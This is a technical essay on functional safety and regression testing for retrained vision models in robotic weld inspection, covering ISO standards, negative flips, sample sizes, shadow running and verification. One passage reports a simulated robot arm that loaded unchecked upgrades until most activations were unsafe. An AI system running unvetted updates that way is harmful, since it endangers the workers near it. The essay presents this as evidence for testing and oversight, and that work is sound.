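The curtain has to be far enough from the arm for the arm to stop before a person reaches it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) names ISO 13855 as the standard that relates this placement to approach speed and stopping performance. Its basic formula is:

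*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

*S* is the minimum distance, *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, and *T* is the time from the broken beam to a complete stop. *C* allows for how far a hand can reach through before the curtain reacts. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a stopping time of 0.5 seconds, the curtain must stand at least 0.8 metres plus *C* away.

Other devices limit the arm itself. Mechanical stops block part of its range. Monitoring software measures its position and speed and stops it at a set limit, whatever the main program has commanded. Where people and robots share a space, ISO 10218 provides for two further methods. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm as a person approaches. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the arm can strike or press.

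A safety controller connects these devices to the robot's drives and brakes. Because an ordinary computer can freeze while the arm is moving, the controller typically has two channels that check each other, so that a single fault stops the robot instead of disabling its protection.

ISO 13849-1 rates the reliability of such functions by performance level, from PL a (lowest) to PL e (highest). A function at PL d may fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. IEC 62061 uses a parallel scale of safety integrity levels, or SIL. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, lists these default ratings from part 2 of ISO 10218:

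| Safety function | Required result | Default rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Hazardous functions that the protective devices control must cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Speed stays within a set limit of at most 250 mm per second | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions must cease | PL c or SIL 1 |

The emergency stop has the lowest rating because it works only if someone presses the button in time. The standards therefore treat it as a complement to the automatic devices, not as the main protection.

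### A model that detects people

A model that detects people and stops the arm clearly performs a safety function. Factories have reason to want one because conventional protection stops the robot more often than necessary. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) criticises existing certifiable methods for always assuming worst-case human motion. A model that tracks a person's posture and predicts their next movement could let the arm keep working while someone stands safely nearby.

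*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main difficulty, which is that AI perception is probabilistic while industrial standards require deterministic behaviour. Its prototype runs perception, computing and control in two independent channels. The paper presents this as a route towards PL d but does not claim that the prototype is certified.

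Two channels protect well against a broken processor but offer little protection against a flaw in the weights if both run the same model, because both will then miss the same person. TR 5469 uses the term "systematic failure" for a failure that follows deterministically from a cause and that only a modification can eliminate. A flaw in the weights fits this description. Retraining can remove such a flaw or introduce a new one.

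Retraining can also invalidate a safety margin. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* uses conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on known examples and then draws a region large enough to contain the true answer with a chosen frequency. Suppose 95% of a model's errors in locating a hand are below 8 centimetres, so the robot allows for that much error. If an update raises the figure to 12 centimetres and nobody measures it again, the robot will keep using an 8-centimetre margin that was valid only for the old weights.

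### What the standards contain on machine learning

ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself and includes clauses on monitoring speed and limiting stopping time, stopping distance and range of motion. Part 2 covers the installed application and includes clauses on protective equipment, shared workspaces and validation. Both editions added cybersecurity requirements and more detail on functional safety. Neither table of contents lists a clause on machine learning.

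The general requirements still apply to a robot that uses a trained model. Under Part 2, a company can validate only an application as collaborative, never a robot by itself. So if an update changes how the arm moves around people, the company can't rely on the arm's own features alone. Because no clause covers retraining, though, engineers largely have to judge for themselves when new weights require a new assessment.

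ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and also covers AI used to design safety functions. It notes that mature functional-safety standards don't deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

Its introduction warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. This applies closely to robots that keep retraining. The report adds that repeated training on common observations can make a model worse at recognising rare but real ones. A person detector that trains every week on people walking past might get better at detecting them and worse at detecting someone crouching behind a pallet.

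A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, describes a similar scope for it, with specific details on machine learning and a discussion of how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so companies that share updates today can't yet rely on it as a settled specification.

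### One network for two tasks

Quality control and safety are hard to separate when one network does both jobs. Engineers may build such a network to save computing power. Its early layers process the image once, and two branches use the resulting features, one to detect defects and the other to detect people.

Suppose the shared layers produce two feature values for a person standing near the arm, 0.6 for an upright outline and 0.3 for clothing texture. The person branch adds them and stops the arm if the total is 0.8 or more. Here the total is 0.9, so the arm stops.

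The plant then retrains the network to find the new crack. Training adjusts the shared layers to respond more strongly to thin dark lines, which also lowers the outline feature for the same person to 0.4. The score is now 0.7, and the arm keeps moving. No weight in the person branch has changed, so an engineer who compared only that branch before and after the update would find no difference. A test on weld images wouldn't reveal the problem and might show a clear improvement.

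Freezing the shared layers prevents this. If training changes only the defect branch, the person branch gives exactly the same output for the same image. The update must also not change how images are prepared or any running averages used to scale the network's features. But the defect branch then has to find the crack using existing features, which may not be good enough. Adding images of people to the training data is more flexible, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will still detect everyone it detected before.

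In a fleet that averages weights, freezing the shared layers works only if every robot does it. If one robot in a fleet of twelve leaves them unfrozen by mistake, a twelfth of its change to those layers reaches the person detectors on all the robots.

Even two separate networks can interfere with each other if they run on the same computer. If a larger defect-detection model delays the person detector by 0.1 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second comes 16 centimetres closer before the arm begins to stop.

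### The argument from separation

There is a plausible argument that none of this should stop factories from sharing inspection updates freely. A vision update can't hurt workers, it goes, because a separate system protects them. If the model makes a mistake, the light curtain still stops the arm. The argument rests on three premises, the last of which extends it from workers to everyone else:

1. The protective devices don't use the updated model.
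2. Engineers set those devices for every movement the new model can cause.
3. No missed defect endangers anyone later.

An ordinary light curtain with its own safety controller doesn't use the vision model. With a shared network, protective devices do use the model, and they can also depend on it in less obvious ways. Some cells automatically suspend a light curtain briefly to let a pallet through, which engineers call muting. If a vision model identifies the approaching object as a pallet, the model is part of the safety function, even if its developers think of it as a logistics tool. Someone therefore has to trace where the model's output goes, including any signal that can switch off a protective device or change its settings.

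Whether the devices cover every movement depends on how engineers chose the limits. If they assumed the arm's top speed, heaviest load and full permitted range, and the safety controller enforces those limits, new weights can't take the arm beyond them. If they relied on the arm's usual path, an update can invalidate their work. For example, a new guidance model might send the arm past at head height, where a force limit acceptable for contact with a forearm may be too high for contact with a face.

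In A3's *ISO10218 Update Roberta Nelson Shea full interview*, Shea, who works on compliance at the robot maker Universal Robots, says many users wrongly assume that a speed limit set in the robot also applies to external axes, such as a track that carries the robot. The limit applies to such an axis only if someone has specifically implemented it, and the 2025 standard has new requirements on this point.

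The premise about missed defects does not hold for the seat welds, just as it would not for brake parts or pressure vessels. It is more reasonable for a cosmetic scratch on a plastic cover. The same inspection software can serve either kind of product, so whether a change to the vision model affects safety depends on what the plant makes.

The argument also depends on people staying outside the protected area, and faulty sensing can bring them in. In June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator at an auto-parts plant in Alabama, entered a robot cell to troubleshoot a sensor fault. A machine started up and a robotic arm struck her, fatally injuring her. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* attributes the death to the company's failure to enforce its procedures for cutting power before anyone enters. In the 15 minutes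 before the accident, workers had entered cells at least five times in front of supervisors without following those procedures.

The sensor fault didn't disable any protection, but it gave someone a reason to go in. A vision update that causes frequent false rejects or stoppages could give workers a reason to go in many times a shift. Cutting the power before entry would still protect them if they did it every time, even after repeated stoppages.

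For the twelve welding robots, a change to the inspection model doesn't affect workers' safety if the model only sorts welds, the protective devices are independent of it, and people cut the power before they enter. But an update that makes the model miss cracks could still endanger the people who will sit in the seats.

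## What testing can show about an update before it is used

To find out whether an update makes the model miss more defects, a plant can run the old and new models on the same photographs of welds whose condition it already knows. The comparison is easy to run, but it takes much more work to collect enough defective welds and establish for certain which ones are defective.

### A better average can hide a regression

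Suppose the car-seat maker has collected every defective weld from five days of production, 600 with familiar defects and 30 with the new crack. The old model catches 588 of the familiar defects and none of the cracks, so it misses 42 of the 630, or 6.7%. An update trained on photographs of the crack misses 23, or 3.7%.

| | New model catches | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model catches | 575 | 13 |
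| Old model misses | 32 | 10 |

The update is better on average, but it has 13 regressions, which are defects that the old model caught and the new one misses. It also catches 32 defects that the old model missed, 27 of them cracks. On the familiar defects alone, the new model is worse, with 20 misses instead of 12. If the 13 regressions are all pores near the end of the seam, the update has replaced one weakness with another, and the plant's later checks may not catch those pores because people designed the checks around the old model's weaknesses.

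*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) named these cases negative flips and proposed measuring them directly. The negative flip rate is the number of samples that the old model judged correctly and the new one judges wrongly, divided by the total number of samples. In the table it is 13 out of 630, or 2.1%. But the fleet inspected 120,000 welds in those five days, and 13 out of 120,000 is only 0.01%. A plant therefore needs separate rates for defective and good parts, because the good parts would dominate a combined rate.

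Regressions occur even when the task has not changed. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one network design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they gave different answers on 10.4% of the test images. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) points out that two models that are each right half the time on a yes-or-no question could in principle disagree on every case.

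### Training an update to regress less

Yan and colleagues also proposed a remedy called focal distillation. The training program compares the new model's output with the correct label, and also penalises the new model for differing from the old model's output, more heavily on images that the old model got right. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and left the error rate almost unchanged (30.29% before, 30.47% after). Averaging the outputs of many networks cut the negative flip rate further, to 1.70%, but required 187 million weights instead of 12 million.

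Adding a category, such as a new type of crack, makes regressions more likely. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) explain that new categories shrink the old ones' margins, the correct category's lead in score over the next best. A small shift can then change the model's answer. When Ricci and colleagues added categories to an ImageNet model without a countermeasure, 9.15% of the test images from the old categories flipped from right to wrong.

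The method gives the new categories a bonus during training and removes it afterwards, which forces the network to learn wider margins for the old ones. The network also learns from the outputs of the old model and a separately trained new one. The negative flip rate fell to about 6%, eliminating roughly a third of the regressions.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a line of research that keeps the old model running alongside the new one and, for each sample, chooses between their predictions or combines them. In weld inspection, the simplest version would reject a weld if either model flags it. The fleet would then miss only the 10 defects that both models miss, and would still catch every defect that the old model caught. However, this would take twice the computing, and the fleet would wrongly reject every good weld that either model flags.

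It would help to know in advance which parts an update will get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested easily computed signals for predicting such errors in language models, including how far an update shifts the output on a given sample. None worked everywhere. Errors in vision models may be easier to predict, but for now a plant has to check an update's verdicts on parts whose condition it already knows.

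### How many defective samples a test needs

Suppose an update misses a share *p* of all defects. It catches any one randomly chosen defect with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent defects in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The plant wants a model this bad to have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the test needs 299 defective welds. If the update catches all of them, the plant can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. This means that a model that misses 1% or more of defective welds would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that there is a 95% probability that this update's miss rate is below 1%.

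| Miss rate to rule out | Defects needed, none missed | Time at one robot | Time across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 days | 0.2 days |
| 2% | 149 | 15 days | 1.2 days |
| 1% | 299 | 30 days | 2.5 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 days | 25 days |

The times use the familiar defects, of which each robot sees 10 a day and the fleet 120.

Aerospace companies use the first row to qualify human inspectors. According to ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, an inspector who finds all 29 cracks in a test of 29 has shown a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Even 29 flawed specimens can be hard to obtain, and NASA has published guidance on demonstration tests that use fewer.

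A test that allows no misses often rejects good models. The fleet's current model misses 2% of familiar defects and would catch 299 in a row only about once in 400 attempts. A model that misses 0.5% would fail 78% of the time. The plant can allow one miss and keep the same confidence if it collects 473 defects instead of 299.

The formula also assumes that the defects are independent and equally hard to find. Thirty-six photographs of one bad part count as one defect, and cracks from a single coil of steel may look so alike that testing on 50 of them provides little more information than testing on 5. ASTM requires all 29 flaws to be the same type and size, because larger flaws are easier to find. Other factors also affect detection. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026), the detectability of flaws in weld images varied over a range from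 15 to 40 microns, largely because weld thickness varied.

A good result on 299 familiar defects therefore provides almost no evidence about the new crack, which has to be tested separately. The affected robot produces six cracked welds a day, so collecting 29 takes 5 days and collecting 299 takes 50. The other eleven robots produce none, so they can't speed this up. Within a week the plant could show that the update catches at least nine in ten of the cracks, but showing a higher detection rate would take longer. Welders could make cracked samples on purpose, though artificial cracks may be easier to see than real ones.

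### Pooling counts instead of images

For familiar defects, the fleet can test an update on 299 defective welds in two and a half days without moving any images. Each robot runs the same update on its own defective welds and reports how many it judged and how many it missed. If the three plants report 0 misses out of 100, 0 out of 100 and 0 out of 99, the total is 0 out of 299, the same result a central team would get from all the photographs.

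*FLAM* (2026) applied this idea to federated learning and matched the results of centralised evaluation on a set of common measures. Witt and colleagues say the approach is useful because maintaining a shared test set is often impractical where manufacturing sites can't pool their data.

Plants have to send counts rather than percentages, because averaging percentages can give the wrong overall rate. If one plant misses 0 of 10 defects and another misses 10 of 100, their average miss rate is 5%, but together they miss 9.1%. The overall AUROC can't be calculated from each plant's AUROC either, since it also depends on how defective parts at one plant score against good parts at another. Counts, like shared weights, can reveal which defects a plant produces.

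The pooled figure is an average for the fleet, and it describes each robot well only if the robots are similar. Suppose one robot has a dirty lens and misses 5% of its defects, while the other eleven miss none. That robot contributes about 25 of the 299 defects and has a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of catching them all, in which case the fleet passes. The fleet does miss fewer than 1% of defects on average (0.4%), even though the robot with the dirty lens misses 5%. The plant could examine each robot's count separately, but 25 defects without a miss would rule out only miss rates above about 11%.

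Differences between cameras can change how images are classified even when the weights are identical. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment on mobile devices in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on at least one device model. The causes included image compression and the processing that cameras apply before the vision model receives the picture. Twelve identical stations should differ much less than a mixed collection of phones, but a count from each robot's own camera is still better evidence about that robot than a laboratory result.

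### Finding the defects that the model missed

Testers can't measure a model's miss rate by checking only the welds it rejected. Every defect they confirm that way is one the model caught, so the measured miss rate is zero no matter how many cracked welds it passed.

Active learning is a common way to save labour, in which people label only the images that the model classifies with the least confidence. *Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products* (2021) warns that this can also leave defective parts out of the record when the model passes them as good and does not select them for labelling.

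Testers have to establish the true condition of the weld with a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as an X-ray or cutting the weld open. Medicine makers may soon face a formal requirement of this kind. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft of European rules for AI in drug manufacturing, would require companies to verify test labels to "a very high degree of correctness", for example by using several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. It would also require enough test data in every subgroup, such as each type of defect, to support a statistical conclusion.

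One weld in 200 has a familiar defect, so collecting 299 welds with one means examining about 59,800. This takes the 2.5 days shown in the table if the fleet checks every weld independently by X-ray, but 25 days if it X-rays a random tenth.

Checking every rejected part and a random sample of the passed ones takes less work than checking every part. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes this arrangement for sensors made for a particle detector at CERN. Inspectors see every image that the model flags as suspicious, along with 10% of those it classifies as normal. The extra images help reveal defects the model missed. They also keep the inspectors alert, because people who see only suspicious images tend to approve every alarm.

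In the welding fleet, the model missed 2.4 defects a day across all twelve robots before the crack appeared. A 10% sample would find about one of these every four days, which is too slow to measure the miss rate of each new update. At the affected robot, the model now misses 6.2 defects a day, so the sample would probably expose the new crack within two or three days. The same X-rays would supply the first correctly labelled photographs for retraining.

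### Twenty updates instead of one

A fleet that retrains often gives bad updates more chances to pass testing. If each bad update independently has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of twenty passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A robot that retrains every night produces twenty updates in under three weeks, though only the bad ones count towards the twenty in this calculation.

Retesting after a failure has the same effect on a smaller scale. ASTM describes an option that lets an inspector who misses one of 29 cracks try 17 more and qualify by finding them all. An inspector who detects exactly 90% of cracks has a 4.7% chance of passing the first round and another 2.5% chance of qualifying through the second. The overall chance is 7.2%, above the 5% that either result alone suggests.

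A plant can compensate by making each test stricter. To keep the chance of ever accepting a bad update below 5% over twenty tests, it can allow each test a 0.25% chance of error. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% or more then takes 597 defects with no misses, or 5 days of the fleet's familiar defects. This is about twice the sample needed for a test with a 5% chance of error.

If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the plant can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving it for each later one. The total never exceeds 5%, and each new test needs about 69 more defects than the one before. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops methods with the same aim for AI systems that keep revising how they analyse data. Its methods freeze each update before generating the data that will test it, so the update can't have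 adapted to the test.

Small losses can also add up across updates that each pass testing. Tests usually allow a slight decline, because no sample is large enough to prove that there is none. Suppose the plant accepts any update that cuts false rejects and raises the miss rate by no more than half a percentage point. Ten such updates could raise the miss rate from 2% to 7%.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this decline as "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules that didn't control errors over the whole series of updates. Rules that controlled those errors reduced bio-creep without blocking many useful updates.

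*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* recommends comparing every update with one fixed reference, which stops small losses from adding up. But the reference becomes outdated as the fleet improves. If the fleet's miss rate has fallen from 2% to 1%, a rule based on the original model would still let it rise to 2.5%. The plant can guard against both problems by testing each update against both the original and the current model, though the update must then pass two tests.

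### Reusing the same test images

New defects are scarce, so plant staff will want to reuse their 299 labelled welds, but the images gradually lose their value as evidence with reuse. Even if the training program never has access to the images, it receives the pass or fail result for each attempt. If it keeps producing updates until one passes, it may select one that happens to suit those particular welds.

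*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses this leak. Its method reveals only whether each update is accepted or rejected, and divides the permitted error over every possible sequence of decisions. Over twenty pass-or-fail tests, the program might propose an update in about a million possible situations. If a permitted error of 5% is shared equally among them, an update must catch all of 1,678 defects to pass, which is about two weeks of the fleet's familiar defects. That is a large set, but a fresh set of 597 for each test would take 11,940 in total.

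This is what protection against the worst case requires. Studies of reused benchmarks often find less overfitting than the theory allows for, according to the same paper. A plant that retrains monthly on ordinary production images can probably reuse its test set a few times with little risk. An automated search through hundreds of candidates is riskier. At EcoFlow, for instance, a language model searches for better training methods, and the system of He and colleagues keeps the detector with the best validated result. That detector's score will tend to overstate its performance, so a final check should use images not used in the search.

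The PIC/S draft would make companies record which data they used for testing, when and how many times, and keep developers away from that data. It covers only models that stay fixed in use and rules out continuously learning models for critical tasks. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing that position. Another weakness of old test images is that they show last season's steel and lighting, which no statistical method can correct.

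### Merged and compressed models

A test result applies only to the exact weights that were tested. In federated learning, each site may have tested the model it sent to the server, but nobody has yet tested the merged model. Averaging two good networks can produce a bad one, so the sites have to test again after merging.

Medical studies show why each site should run that test itself. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) compared local and merged models at each of 33 sites. At many sites, the merged model ranked cases by risk more accurately (measured by AUROC), but its predicted probabilities generally matched the outcomes less closely. An inspection station with that problem would need a new threshold, because a score of 0.5 might correspond to a different actual probability than it did before the merge.

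The merged model also did poorly at sites that had not taken part in training. Its AUROC there was 0.550, barely above chance, compared with 0.656 for a model trained on pooled data. The study used medical records, not photographs of welds, but a fourth plant joining the fleet would still have good reason to test the shared model before relying on it.

Peer-to-peer averaging makes testing even harder, because plants can combine their defect counts only if every robot ran the same weights. If the robots' models differ, each must be tested on its own 299 defects, which takes 30 days, and the next exchange makes the result obsolete.

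A model's weights can also change when engineers prepare it to run on a robot. To make the model fit on a small computer, they often compress it by storing each weight as one of 256 levels instead of a precise decimal number, a method called INT8 quantisation. They usually accept the compressed version if it is as accurate as the original.

In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) compared networks' answers before and after conversion on 7,854 photographs. Compressing one network with a common tool changed 4.07% of its answers but lowered its accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points, because compression corrected 102 errors and introduced 114 new ones. The other changes were from one wrong answer to another. The tool also needs a small sample of images to calibrate the compression. Two versions built from different samples disagreed on 3.44% of the photographs, so repeating the procedure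 with a new sample can produce a noticeably different model. On two networks designed for mobile devices, every compressed version lost accuracy, by 2.6 to 84 percentage points. Conversions that kept full precision did not change any answers.

Rane's photographs showed everyday subjects in many categories, including similar breeds of dog. A model that only sorts welds into good and bad might change fewer answers.

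Where accuracy stayed about the same, most of the changed answers were ones the original network had given with little certainty. Rane used this to build a check that needs little computation. It tests whether any answers change after compression on the 200 images where the original model is least certain. The check flagged all 40 converted vision models that had changed at least 0.5% of their answers and none of the exact conversions. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) also compare a model's outputs before and after compression, using mammograms, to identify unreliable results without labels.

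Both checks measure whether the compressed model still behaves like the original. If the original confidently accepts a part with the new crack, a faithful copy will make the same mistake. Missed defects should therefore be counted by testing the compressed version on the robot's own hardware.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new model classifies production parts, but the robot still uses the old model's output to reject welds and records both outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, places this step after tests on stored data and in simulation, and before a staged release to a few machines.

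Running the updated model alongside the current one suits inspection well, because both models can judge the same photograph and the second judgment doesn't affect the weld. The test also uses the factory's current steel and lighting and each robot's own camera, which a stored test set isn't guaranteed to represent.

Shadow running also reduces the number of X-rays, because the plant only has to examine welds on which the models disagree. In the earlier example, they disagreed on 45 defective welds in five days, or 9 a day. If they also disagree on 0.5% of the good welds, that adds about 119 a day. The plant would X-ray 128 welds a day instead of 24,000 and still find every regression and every gain. Subtracting the number of gains from the number of regressions gives the exact difference in missed defects between the two models. Estimating the total number of missed defects still requires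 random samples of passed welds, because nobody examines the defects that both models pass.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried a similar process on a simulated robot arm that received six rounds of new skills. They report that shadow running revealed 40% of upgrade regressions "invisible to sandbox evaluation alone" (a sandbox is an isolated test environment). When the arm loaded every upgrade without checks, it succeeded at 72.9% of tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the full set of checks, including shadow running, success fell to 67.4% and no activations were unsafe.

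Shadow running reveals less about a model that guides an arm. The old model moves the arm, so the next picture depends on the old model's output. The record shows what the new model would have done at each moment, but not where a series of its own movements would have led.

The robot also needs enough computing power for two models. If the same computer runs a person detector, the extra load could delay detection, and the test would create a hazard. A separate computer that receives copies of the images avoids this, although it may not match the robot's hardware exactly.

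### What formal verification can add

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove a statement about every possible input within a defined range, whereas the methods so far test a model only on examples. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) identifies local robustness as the most studied property. For one photograph of a cracked weld, local robustness might mean that the model still classifies the weld as cracked if each pixel becomes brighter or darker by up to 2 levels out of 255. A verification program proves this, finds a counterexample (an altered image that the model misclassifies), or runs out of time.

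Tools for verifying neural networks have become powerful. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its two developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, settled 3,108.

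The problems are still small compared with what a factory needs. Exact verification is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks with more than a few million neurons as still challenging. The competition included one network with 138 million weights, but a benchmark for vision transformers, a newer type of image model, used two networks with fewer than 80,000 weights each. Many of the images had 3,072 input values, whereas one photograph from Bosch's needle station has 1.3 million pixels.

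Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. One competition benchmark used networks trained so that proofs would succeed. One of them classified 83.5% of small photographs of animals and vehicles correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verification program could prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels would make the answer wrong. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

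The proven ranges can be physically tiny. Another benchmark covers camera movement, which is closer to what happens on a production line, but its examples include a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, much smaller than the movement a loose bracket would cause.

Proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a computer can get a different result for a case very close to the boundary. Compression changes the calculation much more than rounding does, so the plant would have to verify the compressed network itself and repeat the verification for each update.

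Verification may be more useful for comparing two versions. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to prove that a changed network behaves like the one it replaces over large parts of the input range, instead of only near chosen examples. The method is intended for networks that engineers shrink and retrain before use. A plant would want a one-sided guarantee that the new model rejects every weld the old one confidently rejects. It wouldn't want full equivalence, since the update is meant to change the verdict on cracked welds. If such a one-sided proof succeeded for a full-size inspection model, it would rule out regressions on those confidently rejected welds without labelled images.

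It would not show that the model recognises the new crack, because someone would first have to define mathematically which possible images show a crack. Nobody can do this, which is why factories train vision models.

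## How a faulty update spreads through a fleet

Some bad updates will pass their tests, and sharing them multiplies the damage. In the welding fleet, an update that raises the miss rate for familiar defects from 2% to 10% lets through 0.8 more defective welds a day if one robot loads it, and 9.6 more if all twelve do. Sharing also weakens the other checks that might have caught the mistake.

### Two checks that make the same mistake

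A factory may inspect an important part twice. If each inspection misses 2% of defects and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same defect 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time. At 120 familiar defects a day across the fleet, about one would escape every three weeks. But if the second robot runs the same model on a similar photograph, it will repeat almost every mistake the first one makes, and the two together will still miss nearly 2% of defects.

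Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. If each check misses a share *p* of defects, and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes (0 if independent, 1 if identical), the share that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Correlation between the two checks | Defects that both miss | Missed per day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 1.2 |
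| 1 | 2% | 2.4 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two checks' misses makes the pair miss about six times as many defects as independent checks would. Using a different camera angle for the second check lowers the correlation. At Bosch's needle station, for example, a defect that glare hid in one view could show in the next. A different angle helps much less if the model fails to flag a certain kind of crack from every angle.

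The two checks may belong to different companies. If a seat maker and the carmaker that buys its seats join the same federated training, the carmaker's incoming inspection will tend to miss the same cracks as the seat maker's robots. Neither company would notice from its own records that the second check had lost most of its value.

Letting several robots vote can also fail if they share the same biases. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that methods which combine several predictions remain vulnerable to correlated biases. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small image-and-language model answered each question seven times and was then retrained with the consensus as the correct label. Its accuracy fell. The paper suggests that the seven answers were so similar that the consensus mostly repeated the model's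 own biases.

### Missed defects that become training labels

A model that labels its own training images labels every defect it misses as a good part. Across the fleet this adds 2.4 wrong labels a day, or 72 in 30 days, which might do little harm because 3,528 defects are labelled correctly in the same period. The new crack is more serious because the affected robot adds 180 photographs of cracked welds in 30 days, all labelled good, with no correctly labelled examples to offset them.

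In *When More References Hurt*, Kalantary and Khoramdel (2026) measured the effect of such mistakes on steel inspection. They filled the memory bank of a PatchCore-like detector with 51,200 patches from eight verified images of good steel, then replaced some with patches of defective steel. They scored the results by AUPRC, which summarises how well the flagged patches match the real defects across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1.

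| Share of the bank that shows defects | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1030 |
| 0.5% | 0.0759 |
| 5% | 0.0632 |
| 20% | 0.0587 |

More than half of the detector's total loss came from the first 0.5% of contamination. One stored patch of a defect is enough to make similar defects look normal, so further copies do less harm. However, the detector was weak even with a clean bank, and a stronger one might lose less.

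A few bad images also matter because of how engineers shrink a memory bank. A common procedure repeatedly picks the patch that differs most from those already chosen, so it tends to pick rare defects. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that this procedure selects far more defective patches than their share of the images would predict.

Filtering unverified images removes many defects but also discards good data. Kalantary and Khoramdel started with two verified images, added eight unverified ones, and discarded the 20% of new patches that differed most from the verified ones. This removed 78.1% of the defective patches, but almost two-thirds of the discarded patches showed good steel that looked unusual. On images not used to design the filter, eight verified images did better than the filtered mixture, with an average area under the precision-recall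 curve (AUPRC) of 0.141 against 0.106. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* also reports that the cleanest memory bank was not the most accurate, because performance often rose as the filter kept more patches, both good and defective.

Engineers who let a model label its own images often keep only the labels it is confident about. *TransMatch* (2025) uses this safeguard in repeated rounds of training to find surface defects in 3D-printed metal. A confidence threshold removes doubtful labels but keeps confident mistakes, such as a cracked weld labeled as sound.

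Errors can grow when a model trains repeatedly on its own labels, though the clearest figures come from outside vision. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained on its own answers about the longest run in a sequence, and the share of correct labels fell from 87.1% to 54.9%. Some of that fall may reflect the larger problems added each round. When the researchers built labels from smaller problems and filtered them, more than 96% were correct in every round. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) found that long training between rounds was harmful. With 50 passes through the data each time, one F1 score for labelling emphasis in speech fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave the most stable results.

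Adding robots doesn't cancel these errors if they all label with the same model. If twelve robots accept the same crack, they produce twelve matching sets of wrong labels, which look like strong agreement. If the model uses a memory bank, a person who finds a missed defect can remove the stored patches that resemble it. Abbas and colleagues explain that this raises the scores of similar defects in future.

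### Losing old skills

Retraining on correctly labelled images can also make a model worse at detecting old defects. Learning to detect a new crack changes weights that also help to detect those defects, and if the new images contain none of them, the training doesn't penalise the model for missing them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

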